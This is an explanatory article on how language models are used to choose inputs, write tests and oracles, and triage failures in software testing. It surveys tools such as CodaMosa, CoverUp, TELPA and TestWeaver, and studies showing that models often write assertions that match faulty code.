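# Language models as decision-makers in software testing, and how reliable they are

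## Which decisions in software testing are handed to a language model?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Tools have long automated much of this work, such as running the tests, measuring how much of the code they reach, and producing huge numbers of random inputs. Human testers kept the parts that require some understanding of what the program is for. Large language models, which learn to continue text by training on vast amounts of text and code, can now do some of that work. They write tests, choose which button to press in an app, state what a function should return, and judge whether a failure is a real bug. How far testers can rely on them depends largely on whether something other than a model can check the answer.

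### One function and its tests

A small function is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Lemieux, Inala and colleagues, in *CODAMOSA*, take as their running example `bump_version`, a Python function that raises a version number: "1.2.2" goes in and "1.2.3" comes out. A *test case* is a short piece of code that calls the program under test with a particular input and, usually, checks what comes back. Here is one:

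```python
def test_bump_version():
    result = bump_version("1.2.2")
    assert result == "1.2.3"
```

The last line is an *assertion*, a condition that must hold for the test to pass. It also serves as the *oracle*, the testers' word for whatever determines whether the observed behaviour is correct. A crash or a person reading the output can also serve as an oracle. Whoever wrote "1.2.3" had to know that it was the right answer, and for most real programs the right answer is hard to know. Testing researchers call this the oracle problem.

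*Coverage* is the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests executes. `bump_version` also accepts a position to raise and a marker for alpha or beta releases, so that `bump_version("1.2.2", 1, "a")` returns "1.3a0". The test above never reaches the code for alpha and beta releases, which lowers its coverage. High coverage doesn't prove that a test is good, because deleting the assertion would leave the coverage unchanged.

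A *mutant* is a copy of the program with a small deliberate fault, such as a `bump_version` that adds two instead of one. The test gets "1.2.4" from that copy and fails, as it should. A test that passes on the mutant is too weak to detect the fault.

A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. For example, a test that downloads the latest published version number from a server and then raises it with `bump_version` will fail whenever the server is down, even if `bump_version` works correctly.

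A *fuzzer* runs a program on a large number of generated inputs, most of them odd, to try to make it crash. The crash serves as the oracle, so the correct output doesn't have to be known. Someone still has to decide whether a crash is a bug. For example, `bump_version` raises an exception when it receives a string of random characters, which is a reasonable way to handle invalid input.

### How a model writes a test

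A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few characters. The model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. The surrounding software divides the scores by a number called the *temperature*, exponentiates them and rescales the results into probabilities that add up to one. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Suppose the model has written `assert bump_version("1.2.2") == "1.2.` and scores "3" at 5 and "2" at 3, with every other token negligible. The software then picks "3" about 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. At zero it takes the token with the top score. A low temperature makes the output more repeatable, although output can still vary at zero, but it doesn't make the output more correct. If "2" had the higher score,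 a low temperature would consistently produce the wrong assertion. Users can't always set the temperature. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, used Claude Opus 4.8 to help screen papers and reported that the model's interface offered no temperature setting.

A likely continuation can be false. In testing, a *hallucination* is output that presents something invented as fact: a function the library doesn't have, a rule nobody wrote, a button that isn't on the screen, or a bug that doesn't exist. Mughal and Bilal use the term more narrowly, for claims about behaviour that the system does not show. Of their 83 studies, 60 dealt with the problem in some way, and in 44 the researchers had observed it in their own results. Some hallucinations are found much sooner than others. A call to an invented function `bump_minor` stops the test with an error on its first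 run, but a test based on an invented rule, such as that "1.2.9" should become "1.3.0", runs normally and then fails on a correct program.

### The loop and the four decisions

Most tools that use a model for testing share the same basic loop.

```
propose  -->  run  -->  observe  -->  revise
   ^                                     |
   +-------------------------------------+
```

The tool asks the model for a test, runs it, and includes the results (error messages, lines of code reached, a pass or a fail) in the next request. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (Augusto, Bertolino and colleagues, 2025) maps 130 papers and finds that tools for testing single functions often include a checking stage, which discards invalid tests or returns them to the model for repair. According to *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a tool can also use this feedback to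 ask for a different test or redirect the search. The right response depends on what went wrong, which is far easier to diagnose for a missing import than for a failed assertion.

A model may make up to four decisions in this loop: which input to try, which action to take next, what result is correct, and whether a failure is a bug.

Inputs are the safest thing to ask a model for, because running one is easy and shows whether it was useful. If the model proposes `bump_version("1.2.2")`, the tool can make the call, measure whether it reached new code, and discard it if not. An input can be useful even if the rest of the model's test is wrong. In an example from Lemieux and colleagues, the model wrote an assertion with an incorrect expected value, but it called the function on a valid version string, which random search had almost no chance of producing. CodaMosa, their tool for reviving a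 stalled search, kept the call. However, running inputs can't reveal useful ones that were never proposed. *Generative AI in Software Testing* (Dasanayake, Mohanani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 testing practitioners in May and June 2025, and 47 agreed at least somewhat that a model may overlook important scenarios.

The choice of the next action matters when the program's state changes during the test. Suppose `bump_version` runs behind a web page for publishing software. A tester has to log in, open a project and press "new release" before any version number appears, and each screen determines what is possible next. A model that operates the page has to choose again after every step, as DroidAgent and GPTDroid do when they explore mobile apps. An impossible action, such as pressing a button that isn't there, will fail, but the page won't block a pointless action or one that publishes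 a release nobody wanted. Often nothing else in the loop checks whether an action was sensible. Liang and colleagues point out that reaching a screen demonstrates exploration, while checking that the screen meets a requirement takes an oracle.

When a language model supplies the expected result for a test, there is often nothing independent to check it against. For example, `bump_version("1.2.9")` should return "1.2.10" by the usual convention, which treats each part of a version number as a whole number, but a model thinking in decimals might write "1.3.0" into the assertion. The program returns "1.2.10" and the test fails, which shows that either the program or the assertion is wrong, but not which. If the tool copied the program's output into the test, the test would pass even if the program had a bug. A written specification, an independently written second program or a person who knows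 the rule could settle the matter, but quite often none of these is used. In 42 of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle needed no specification, and in 17 it relied chiefly on the model's own knowledge.

After a test fails, somebody has to decide what the failure means, a task testers call *triage*. Liang and colleagues note that when an assertion fails, the fault may lie in the test, the program, the environment or the reading of the requirement. A model doing triage has the output of the run and whatever else the tool supplies. Testora, for instance, compares the stated purpose of a code change with the program's behaviour before and after it. The developers who maintain the program make the final decision on the failures that reach them, and can reject a bug report or fix the fault it describes. If a tool silently drops every failure that the model labels a false alarm,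 the model makes the final decision on those failures.

### Suggesting and ruling

On any of the four decisions, a model *suggests* when something else can overturn its answer before it takes effect, and *rules* when nothing can. Which one happens depends on the tool around the model and can't be determined from the output. For example, a model might wrongly assert that "1.2.9" becomes "1.3.0". If a developer reviews the assertion before adding the test to the project, the model has made a poor suggestion and the developer deletes it. If the assertion goes straight into an automatic check that blocks the next release, the model has ruled wrongly on what the program should do.

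Mughal and Bilal's review covers 83 studies. In 65 of them the model writes an oracle that some other mechanism applies, in 16 the model itself is the judge, and in two it validates an oracle from elsewhere. The 65 are less reassuring than they may look, because the expected value still comes from the model. A test runner that executes a model's assertion checks the program against the assertion, but never checks the assertion against what the program's developers intended. Mughal and Bilal therefore argue that a label such as "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict is reached, but not why anyone should trust it. They want testers to ask what they could point to if someone disputed the verdict. They present this as a conceptual claim and did not measure error rates for each kind of authority a verdict can rest on. They also accept that a defective specification can be a worse guide than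 a well-tested second program.

If a person reviews a language model's decision before it takes effect, the decision becomes a suggestion, provided the person can tell a good answer from a bad one. Of the practitioners whom Dasanayake and colleagues surveyed, 48 of 64 agreed at least somewhat that generated results are hard to evaluate or trust. When asked to pick up to three main risks, 43 chose incorrect results or assertions, more than chose any other risk. One test lead preferred a few relevant tests to "hundreds of bad or irrelevant test cases". A reviewer facing hundreds of plausible tests has little time to check whether each expected value is right.

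### From Codex to agents

Researchers trained neural networks to write tests before general-purpose models were good at it. AthenaTest, an early example, learned from pairs of code and tests. OpenAI's Codex, a GPT-3 model further trained on code from 55 million GitHub repositories, could write a plausible test from a prompt alone. The tools of 2022 and 2023 mostly used such models for narrow tasks. TestPilot supplied a function's details and documentation and used the errors from each run to repair the test, and CodaMosa used Codex only when its search had stalled. Research then grew quickly, with Augusto and colleagues finding four papers from 2020 to 2022, 14 from 2023 and 84 from 2024.

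By 2026 much of the newer work uses *agents*, programs that call a model repeatedly, let it operate tools such as a test runner or a browser, and act on its choices. An agent can pick the input, take the actions, write the expected result and triage the failure in a single run, so one model may now make decisions that earlier tools kept separate. Some designs, such as Nexus and CANDOR, divide the work again by having several agents discuss what the correct result is. Liang and colleagues caution that agents with the same model and context can make correlated errors, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the result is correct.

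In the mid-2025 survey behind Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), 62% of respondents whose work includes creating test cases used AI for that task. Dasanayake and colleagues surveyed a much smaller sample at about the same time and found that 16 of 64 respondents used generative AI in testing regularly and another 18 had tried it. They describe its use mainly as support within existing ways of working. Neither survey covers the recent growth in the use of agents. In Google's survey, 61% of respondents had never used AI in a mode where it works unsupervised in the background. According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), the share of respondents who use AI agents daily at work, for any purpose, rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026.

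In the review by Mughal and Bilal, 20 of the studies that relied mainly on one model family used a GPT model, always GPT-3.5 or a model of the GPT-4 class. Many published error rates therefore come from older models than testers use today.

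## How does a model help when automated test search stops making progress?

Programs that write tests automatically are older than language models. EvoSuite, for Java, and Pynguin, for Python, generate tests, measure coverage, and vary the best tests to reach more code. This search is fast and doesn't require understanding the program, but it often stops reaching new code. Several tools now ask a language model for a new test when that happens, then run the test to see whether it is useful.

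### How evolutionary search writes tests

The search keeps a population of tests, changes them at random and retains the best. MOSA, one of the algorithms in Pynguin, works through one module (a single Python file) as follows:

1. It lists the module's lines and branches as targets, along with the functions it can call.
2. It generates a population of random tests, 50 by default in Pynguin. Each test is a short sequence of calls with random arguments.
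3. It runs the tests and stores the shortest ones that together cover everything reached so far in an *archive*.
4. It makes random changes, or *mutations*, to the tests in the population, such as replacing one number with another.
5. It runs the changed tests and updates the archive if one of them covers a new target, or an old target with fewer statements.
6. It keeps the tests with the highest *fitness*, a score that usually depends on coverage, and returns to step 4. When time runs out, the archive is the finished test suite.

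These mutations change the tests, whereas a mutant is a changed copy of the program.

The method works well when a small change to a test has a fair chance of reaching new code. If a function treats negative numbers differently, for instance, the search will soon try one. Strict formats are much harder. Early tests of `bump_version` pass it `None` or a string of random characters, and the function raises an exception at once. A random string of five printable characters has the form "1.2.2" (digit, dot, digit, dot, digit) about once in 7.7 million tries. The search can't approach the format gradually either, because a string with one dot in the right place raises the same exception as a string with none. It adds no coverage, so the search has no basis for keeping it.

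An automated test search reaches a *coverage plateau* when new tests stop reaching new code, which can happen early. In *Enhancing LLM-based Test Generation for Hard-to-Cover Branches via Program Analysis*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the test generator Pynguin on 27 Python projects. It covered 44.8% of branches on average within about 2.6 minutes, but only 48.8% after the full 20 minutes.

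### How CodaMosa uses a model

CodaMosa, published in 2023, was an influential early design for using a model when test search stalls. It runs MOSA as usual and counts consecutive rounds without an increase in coverage. When the count passes 25, CodaMosa sends ten queries to the model, which was Codex in the original version.

Each query concerns one function. CodaMosa scores the coverage of every public function from 0 to 1 and draws one at random, with a probability proportional to the share still uncovered:

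```
P(f) = (1 - coverage of f) / (sum of (1 - coverage) over all functions)
```

CodaMosa picks functions with probability proportional to the share of their code that is uncovered. If a module has three functions with coverage of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it picks them with probabilities of about 7%, 33% and 60%. This favors poorly covered functions without always picking one that may be impossible to cover. The effect of this weighting was modest. When Lemieux and colleagues replaced it with a uniformly random choice, coverage was significantly lower on 50 modules and higher on 14, and most of the differences were small.

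The prompt contains as much of the module's source code as fits, followed by a comment and the first line of an unwritten test:

```python
# Unit test for function bump_version
def test_bump_version():
```

Codex continues the text, and the likeliest continuation is the body of a test. CodaMosa cuts the answer off after 200 tokens.

The search can't mutate arbitrary Python, so CodaMosa next translates the answer into the search's own format, a list of simple assignments. For example, it splits `z = foo(bar(2))` into three steps:

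```python
int_0 = 2
var_0 = bar(int_0)
z = foo(var_0)
```

The search can now change the 2 or replace one of the calls. If CodaMosa can't translate a statement, it discards that statement and everything that depends on it, but keeps the rest of the test. It also accepts some code that plain search would never generate. If the model calls a real function from a module that the program imports, CodaMosa lets the search use that function too. It wraps unfamiliar syntax, such as a small inline function, in a statement. The search can swap the variables in that statement but doesn't change its inner workings.

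CodaMosa mutates the translated tests once and lets them compete with the existing population. If the population doesn't change, the queries were useless, and CodaMosa doubles the waiting period from 25 rounds to 50, then 100, and so on. It therefore queries the model less and less often on modules where the model doesn't help.

On the module that contains `bump_version`, plain search covered 18.4% of the code on average over 16 runs. A version that spent all its time querying Codex covered 64.5%, and CodaMosa, which uses both, covered 91.8%. Codex wrote calls with valid version strings, which got past the exception. In the example that Lemieux and colleagues describe, those calls were ordinary and never reached the code that handles a negative or out-of-range position. The position is an integer, and mutation is good at trying unusual integers.

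### What happens to the model's mistakes

Because other parts of CodaMosa filter the model's output, the tool can use a model that is often wrong. If Codex calls `ast.parse`, a real function in a Python library, the translator keeps the call. If it invents `ast.foo`, the translator drops the statement because it finds no such function. Wrong assertions do no harm because CodaMosa ignores the expected values, and Lemieux and colleagues leave the oracle to other tools, including Pynguin's own assertion generators. A test that runs enters the archive only if it adds coverage or is shorter than an existing test that covers the same code.

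CodaMosa could translate an average of 59.3% of the statements Codex generated, ranging from 10.9% to 98.7% across modules. Losing the other statements usually didn't affect coverage, but it did on `sanic.cookies`, a module for handling web cookies, where Codex wrote many statements of the form `cookies[key] = value`, which the translator couldn't process.

Filtering can't make up for a test that the model never writes correctly. On the module where CodaMosa did worst against plain search, the main class required an argument that its code inherited from elsewhere, and Codex usually left it out. The filter also sometimes kept useless statements with unfamiliar syntax inside useful tests, which made mutation less productive.

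### What the experiment found

Lemieux and colleagues tested CodaMosa on 486 modules from 27 Python projects, with 16 ten-minute runs of each method on each module. They had first removed every module that plain search could cover completely in a minute, so the results apply to code that is at least somewhat difficult for search to cover. CodaMosa's coverage was significantly higher than plain search's on 173 modules, by an average of 10 percentage points, and significantly lower on 10, by an average of 4 points. The other 303 showed no significant difference. CodaMosa's coverage was also higher than that of Codex alone on 279 modules and lower on 4, although this comparison puts Codex at a slight disadvantage because the same translator discarded some of its code.

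Lemieux and colleagues tested whether CodaMosa does more than collect the tests that search and the model would each have found separately. They pooled the tests from a run of plain search with those from a run of Codex alone, which gave the pool twice as much time as CodaMosa. Of the 429 modules they could compare, CodaMosa did significantly better than the pool on 72, significantly worse on 43, and about the same on 314. For most modules, then, CodaMosa's advantage over running both methods separately is that it takes half the time. On roughly one module in six, combining the methods achieved something that neither achieved alone.

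The 20 largest gains over plain search suggest what the model contributed. In 15 of them, strings in a special format, such as version numbers, were important. In 7, Codex set up a test by calling functions that plain search had not considered. In 5, it used syntax that the search can't produce.

Most of the losses came from waiting. CodaMosa sent an average of 60 queries per run and spent 413 of its 600 seconds waiting for answers while the search was paused. The researchers estimated that if the model had answered ten times faster on the worst module, CodaMosa would have reached 62.6% coverage in the time that plain search took to reach 43.5%.

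Codex might also have seen the benchmark projects during training, since its training data came from GitHub. Lemieux and colleagues found little overlap between its tests and the projects' own. They also separately examined flutils, the project that contains `bump_version`. It is hosted on GitLab, so it was probably not in the training data. CodaMosa had significantly higher coverage than plain search on seven of the nine flutils modules and lower coverage on one. Nine modules are a small sample, but the gains there were no weaker than elsewhere in the benchmark.

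### Why a higher temperature helped

Among the design choices that Lemieux and colleagues tested, temperature had the most consistent effect. CodaMosa normally ran Codex at 0.8, which gave significantly higher coverage than 0.2 on 113 modules and lower coverage on 9.

A test generator queries the model repeatedly about the same code, and a duplicate test adds no coverage. If the model's most likely test for a function is useless, sampling at a low temperature mostly repeats it. Suppose the useful test begins with a token that the model scores at 2, while the most likely test begins with a token scored at 5. At a temperature of 0.8, each query has a 2.3% chance of producing the useful token, so 60 queries have about a 75% chance of producing it at least once. At 0.2, the chance over 60 queries is about two in 100,000.

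A higher temperature also produces more nonsense, but in CodaMosa the translator or the coverage check removes it, so only the time spent on the query is lost. The result therefore supports variety when something tests each answer and keeps the best. It doesn't apply to a tool that uses the first answer it gets.

### From more attempts to better feedback

CodaMosa's prompt contains the source code and the name of a function, but it doesn't include which lines remain uncovered, what earlier tests did or why they failed. Much of the later work gives the model that information.

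#### CoverUp: error messages and missing lines

Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger (2024), in *COVERUP*, dropped the evolutionary search and had the model write every test. Their tool, CoverUp, measures coverage, then sends the model a short code excerpt with the uncovered lines numbered and requests tests that execute them. CoverUp runs the tests it receives. If a test fails, CoverUp sends the model the error. If a test passes but covers nothing new, CoverUp sends a list of the lines and branches that are still uncovered. It sends at most two such follow-ups. The model can also request the definition of any name in the excerpt, for example to learn how to construct an object.

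CoverUp runs GPT-4o at a temperature of zero. This doesn't contradict CodaMosa's result, because CoverUp changes the prompt after every failure and so doesn't depend on chance to get a different answer.

On 425 modules from CodaMosa's benchmark, CoverUp's tests covered 80% of the lines and branches of the median module. CodaMosa covered 47% when Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger ran it with GPT-4o, and their paper's abstract reports that figure. But the tests from CodaMosa's original experiment, which used the older Codex model, had covered 56%, so CoverUp's lead over CodaMosa's better result is 24 points rather than 33. CoverUp also finished in 4 hours, compared with 71 for CodaMosa, mainly because it sends many queries in parallel while CodaMosa spends ten minutes on each module in turn. CoverUp's model fees were higher, at $399 compared with $265.

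About 60% of CoverUp's successful tests came from the first prompt and 40% from follow-ups. When Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger removed one kind of information at a time, overall coverage fell by 16 percentage points without error messages, 7 without the extra code context, and only 1.5 without coverage information. However, CoverUp wasted more tests without coverage information. It wrote 11,222 test functions, compared with 7,366 for the full tool, and on a third pass over the same code, only 12% of its new functions raised coverage, compared with 67% for the full tool.

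When an assertion fails, CoverUp gives the model the error message and asks it to correct the test. This approach assumes that the program is right, an assumption Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger state because they want tests that will detect future changes. But a correct assertion that exposes an existing bug would also fail, and CoverUp would ask the model to change it.

#### TELPA: call chains and failed tests

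Yang and colleagues returned to searching first with TELPA, which runs Pynguin or CodaMosa until two minutes pass without new coverage, then hands the remaining branches to a model. They argue that two kinds of branch are especially hard. One kind requires a complicated object. In the project typesystem, for example, a branch runs only if the test builds an `Array` containing a list or tuple of `Field` objects. The other kind depends on code elsewhere, such as a function that the `if` condition calls.

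When a target function needs complicated objects, TELPA traces which functions in the module call it and shows the model one of those call chains, since real callers often build the objects. When a branch condition depends on other code, TELPA collects the functions that affect the condition. It also shows the model a few existing tests that reached the function but missed the branch, and tells it to write something different. Removing these counter-examples from the Pynguin version lowered average branch coverage from 64.1% to 55.4%, a larger drop than removing either kind of program analysis.

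In 20 minutes per module, TELPA reached 64.1% branch coverage when it started from Pynguin, compared with 48.8% for Pynguin alone, and 63.5% when it started from CodaMosa, compared with 51.9% for CodaMosa alone. These gains are about 15 and 12 percentage points, which Yang and colleagues report as relative improvements of 31% and 22%. All the tools that needed a model used the same one, so the gains don't come from a stronger model. When Yang and colleagues skipped the search and used TELPA from the start, it reached only 53.5%, because the model's time went to branches that Pynguin covers in seconds.

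Hallucinations, such as calls with parameters that don't exist, were the main cause of the remaining failures. These calls waste queries but produce no misleading tests.

#### TestWeaver: what the program did

Test generation with a model can also stall. In *TestWeaver*, Le, Van and colleagues (2026) followed CoverUp on a module of more than 550 lines and found that 69 of its 120 prompts produced no new coverage, including 30 in a row. They attribute this to the models' weak understanding of what code does when it runs. In one example, they asked GPT-4o for a list of numbers that would reach a particular line in a function of about 30 lines. It proposed 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 and explained that their score of 19 was a multiple of five. The numbers add up to 31, and neither 19 nor 31 is a multiple of five. GPT-4o reached the line in 9 of 100 attempts. When they cut the function down to the statements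 that influence the target line, called a *backward slice*, it succeeded in all 100.

TestWeaver gives the model such a slice for each uncovered line. If several attempts fail, it looks for the existing test that came closest to the line. To reach a line inside nested `if` statements, a test must satisfy each condition in turn, and TestWeaver chooses the test that got as far as the condition nearest the target. It runs that test and writes the observed values into the code as comments:

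```python
x = a + b      # (1) a = 2; b = 3; x = 5
if x > 10:     # (2) x = 5
```

The model no longer has to work out that `x` was 5. It only has to find inputs that make `x` larger than 10.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the model in all three tools, TestWeaver covered 68% of lines on CodaMosa's benchmark, CoverUp 61% and CodaMosa 46%. Removing the runtime values from TestWeaver lowered coverage by 5 points, and removing the closest test lowered it by 6. Replacing the closest test with a randomly chosen one still gave 65%, so much of the benefit seems to come from showing the model any real execution. TestWeaver reached 62% after 26 minutes and $3.93, but needed over two hours and $18.72 to reach 68%. CoverUp stopped improving at 61% after 26 minutes and $4.24.

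Most of the information that CoverUp, TELPA and TestWeaver add comes from running or analysing the program. Error messages, call chains and variable values are more reliable than a model's account of the same code.

### Newer tools and harder comparisons

Some newer tools still combine search with a model. According to *Real-World Fault Detection for C-Extended Python Projects with Automated Unit Test Generation* (2026), Pynguin now includes CodaMosa among its strategies. *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* (Deljouyi, Panichella and Zaidman, 2026) brought the approach to Java with LLMSuite, which calls a model when EvoSuite has gone 20 generations without progress. The paper tested LLMSuite on libraries that process human language, where inputs have strict formats too. One function, for example, runs its main code only when the input is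 a verb that contains an underscore, such as "gave_up", and carries a verb label.

LLMSuite has the model write a first test and then, over five rounds, look for scenarios that its earlier tests missed. The model judges what is missing without coverage data. The resulting tests go into the search. In one example, the search combined "gave_up" with the label for a noun and reached a case that the model's own test had not. When Deljouyi and colleagues gave EvoSuite valid model-written strings but no model-written tests, branch coverage fell slightly below that of plain EvoSuite. This is compatible with an observation by Lemieux and colleagues in CodaMosa, where Codex seemed better than search at putting a string in the right place.

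Other tools, such as *TestForge* (Jain and Le Goues, 2025), work as agents. TestForge starts from a complete test file written by a model, then edits the whole file for up to 25 steps, using test errors and coverage reports. This approach cost an average of $0.63 per file.

These tools are hard to rank fairly because they stop for different reasons. *Testuary* (2026) compares a new agent-based tool with Pynguin, CodaMosa and CoverUp on 45 Python files. Pynguin and CodaMosa stop after a set search time, CoverUp after a set number of attempts per piece of code, and Testuary after at most 500 model responses, so no single budget is equal for all four. The time limit affects CodaMosa in particular, because it spends most of a ten-minute run waiting for the model, and a faster model would let it search more in the same time.

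### What coverage does not measure

Coverage does not measure assertions, so it is only a rough guide to how many bugs a test suite will find. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger excluded a package that generates random data from their comparison because reliable assertions about random values are difficult to write. CodaMosa's tests had run on that package without trouble because they contained no assertions.

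The experiments on LLMSuite show how far coverage and checking can diverge. Deljouyi and colleagues rebuilt CodaMosa for Java and measured the *mutation score*, the share of mutants that the tests detect, alongside branch coverage. The figures are medians over 100 classes:

| Method | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 32.6% | 38.3% |
| EvoSuite (search alone) | 53.3% | 58.0% |
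| CodaMosa, rebuilt for Java | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| LLMSuite | 68.6% | 63.0% |

The rebuilt CodaMosa covered more code than plain search but detected fewer faults in it. LLMSuite improved on search in both respects, by 15 points in coverage but only 5 in mutation score. Deljouyi and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the assertions, which LLMSuite relies on EvoSuite to generate. Jain and Le Goues give a starker example from a file in xarray, a Python library for labelled data, where Pynguin's tests covered 48.4% of the lines but detected only 0.9% of the mutants. The test they reproduce checks only the type of a variable.

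Coverage also treats all inputs that follow the same path alike. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests of complex Java functions, written by four models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Of these, 19.7% failed to compile or run successfully. Some failed because of wrong assertions, and such tests still add to coverage. The tests that ran successfully tried both values of a true-or-false argument more than 93% of the time. They tried a null value in only 34.8% of the cases where one was relevant, an empty value in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. They also rarely checked error-handling code.

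Those gaps resemble the one in the `bump_version` example, where the model wrote sensible calls and mutation supplied the negative and out-of-range positions. Tools that replace the search with a better-informed model lose a source of odd inputs that takes little compute. Setting a coverage target won't always bring those inputs back, since a null or negative value may run only lines that an ordinary value has already run.

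A model can also look for bugs in code that the tests don't reach. IssueSpecter, the tool in *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026), does this and writes reports with severity ratings, steps to reproduce the problem and suggested fixes. Measuring coverage can confirm that a new test reaches such code, but not that a reported bug exists.

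## Can a model know what the correct result should be?

Running a program shows what it does, but a tester needs another source to know what the correct result should be. The oracle problem is hard because most programs have no complete written specification.

A language model can write a plausible expected result for any test, which makes it easy to overlook whether that result is correct. How good the result is depends on the evidence the model had. Models can often infer the intended behaviour from a description of the task, but they do much worse when they also see code that is wrong.

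### Where an expected result comes from

Suppose a model has to complete `assert bump_version("1.2.9") ==`. If the prompt contains the source code, the model can trace what the function returns and use that as the expected result. The test then describes what the program actually does, whether or not that is correct.

A description, such as a comment, a requirement or a bug report, gives the model information about what somebody wanted. It may be vague, out of date or mistaken, but it doesn't change when a programmer makes an error in the code.

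The model also has general knowledge from its training, such as that version 1.2.10 usually follows 1.2.9. This works for common conventions but fails for local ones, so the model would raise a false alarm if a project deliberately went from 1.2.9 to 1.3.0.

Code can also contain traces of what its author intended, mostly in its names. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested four models on 24 Java projects, using both correct code and copies with injected faults. The models mostly wrote assertions that matched what the code did rather than what its developers intended. They did up to 15.4% better on tests with names chosen by developers than on tests with machine-generated names. They were also worse at judging existing assertions than at writing new ones, and in some settings they judged fewer than half correctly.

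### When the code and its test share a mistake

Here is a simplified `bump_version` by a programmer who thought of version numbers as decimals:

```python
def bump_version(version):
    major, minor, patch = map(int, version.split("."))
    patch += 1
    if patch == 10:
        minor += 1
        patch = 0
    return f"{major}.{minor}.{patch}"
```

It turns "1.2.9" into "1.3.0" instead of "1.2.10". A developer now asks a model to test the function. The model reads the code, finds a branch for numbers that reach ten, and covers it:

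```python
def test_patch_rolls_over_at_ten():
    assert bump_version("1.2.9") == "1.3.0"
```

The test passes and runs every line of the function, and its name makes the fault look intended. A tool that keeps any passing test that adds coverage will keep this one. Months later, a developer notices that release 1.2.10 never appeared and removes the faulty branch. The test then fails on correct code, and the developer has to work out whether the fix broke something. A model that had read only "raise the last number by one; each part is a whole number" would probably have written "1.2.10", and its test would have exposed the fault at once.

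The same thing happened in *TinyMonOS*, an operating system that AI wrote entirely, including the compiler that builds it. According to *TinyMonOS* (2026), the tools had a fault in one form of the multiplication instruction. An array test still passed because it used the same wrong formula to write and read the values. Such an assertion can't fail, because the fault changes the expected value along with the actual one. In an experiment reported in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), removing the ways that faults could affect the expected values raised the share of mutants detected from 26% to 46% without adding any assertions.

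Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often models write tests that enforce a fault, meaning that they pass on the faulty code and fail on the correct code. They took 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries, and injected small faults that the projects' own tests didn't detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version, with up to six attempts to make it pass. Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, enforced the fault, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. In one SciPy case, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing component, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that requires the error.

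The tests that revealed faults did so by failing, so a normal test generator would have discarded them. Charoosaei and colleagues kept them only to count them. Of the tests that enforced a fault, 83% to 91% still did so at the end of the project history that the researchers replayed. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit. All these percentages apply to code that contains a fault, and most changes to a mature library may not introduce one. Small injected faults also only approximate the mistakes that programmers make.

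### Tests written before and after the code

When one model writes both a program and its tests, as coding agents often do, the order in which it writes them matters. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, July 2026) compared tests that a model wrote after producing faulty code with tests that it wrote from the task description alone.

They used five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks came from three public collections of Python problems. Each problem has a description, a correct solution and a set of reference tests. HumanEval+ has 164 problems and MBPP has 974, most of them short exercises. BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder problems that draw on 139 libraries.

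The researchers needed programs that were subtly wrong. Each model wrote ten solutions per task at a temperature of 0.8, and the researchers ran them against the reference tests. They kept solutions that gave at least one wrong answer, but dropped any that crashed or failed more than half of the tests. If several solutions to a task remained, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests. The remaining faults are therefore hard to find, and detection rates are low throughout.

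The models then wrote tests under seven conditions. In three of them, the prompt contained the description alone, the description and the faulty code, or the faulty code alone. Three others showed the model the faulty code and added a prompting technique. The model summarised the code first, reasoned step by step before writing (*chain-of-thought*), or drafted tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them (*chain-of-verification*). The seventh imitated a session with a coding assistant, where the conversation already contained a request for a program and the faulty program as the model's own answer, and the user then asked for tests. In every condition, the model could repair tests that didn't compile, but it could not revise assertions after they failed.

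Tests from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults. Tests that followed the faulty code in the same conversation detected about 14%. The table shows how many percentage points of detection each model lost, compared with its tests from the description alone:

| Model | Description and code | Summary first | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
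| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

All of these losses are statistically significant. Reasoning and self-checking didn't close the gap, and for GPT-4.1-mini step-by-step reasoning widened it. A model checking its own tests still has the faulty code as evidence. Adding the description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not significant for any model. Once the code was in the prompt, the models seem to have relied on it almost entirely.

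Even the independent tests missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers selected hard faults and partly because each fault came from a model that had already got the same task wrong. A second attempt from the same description can repeat the misunderstanding. Four of the five models are also the small, cheap versions in their families, and the tasks are short and self-contained, so the gap could be larger or smaller with stronger models and real projects.

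### Triggering a fault and detecting it

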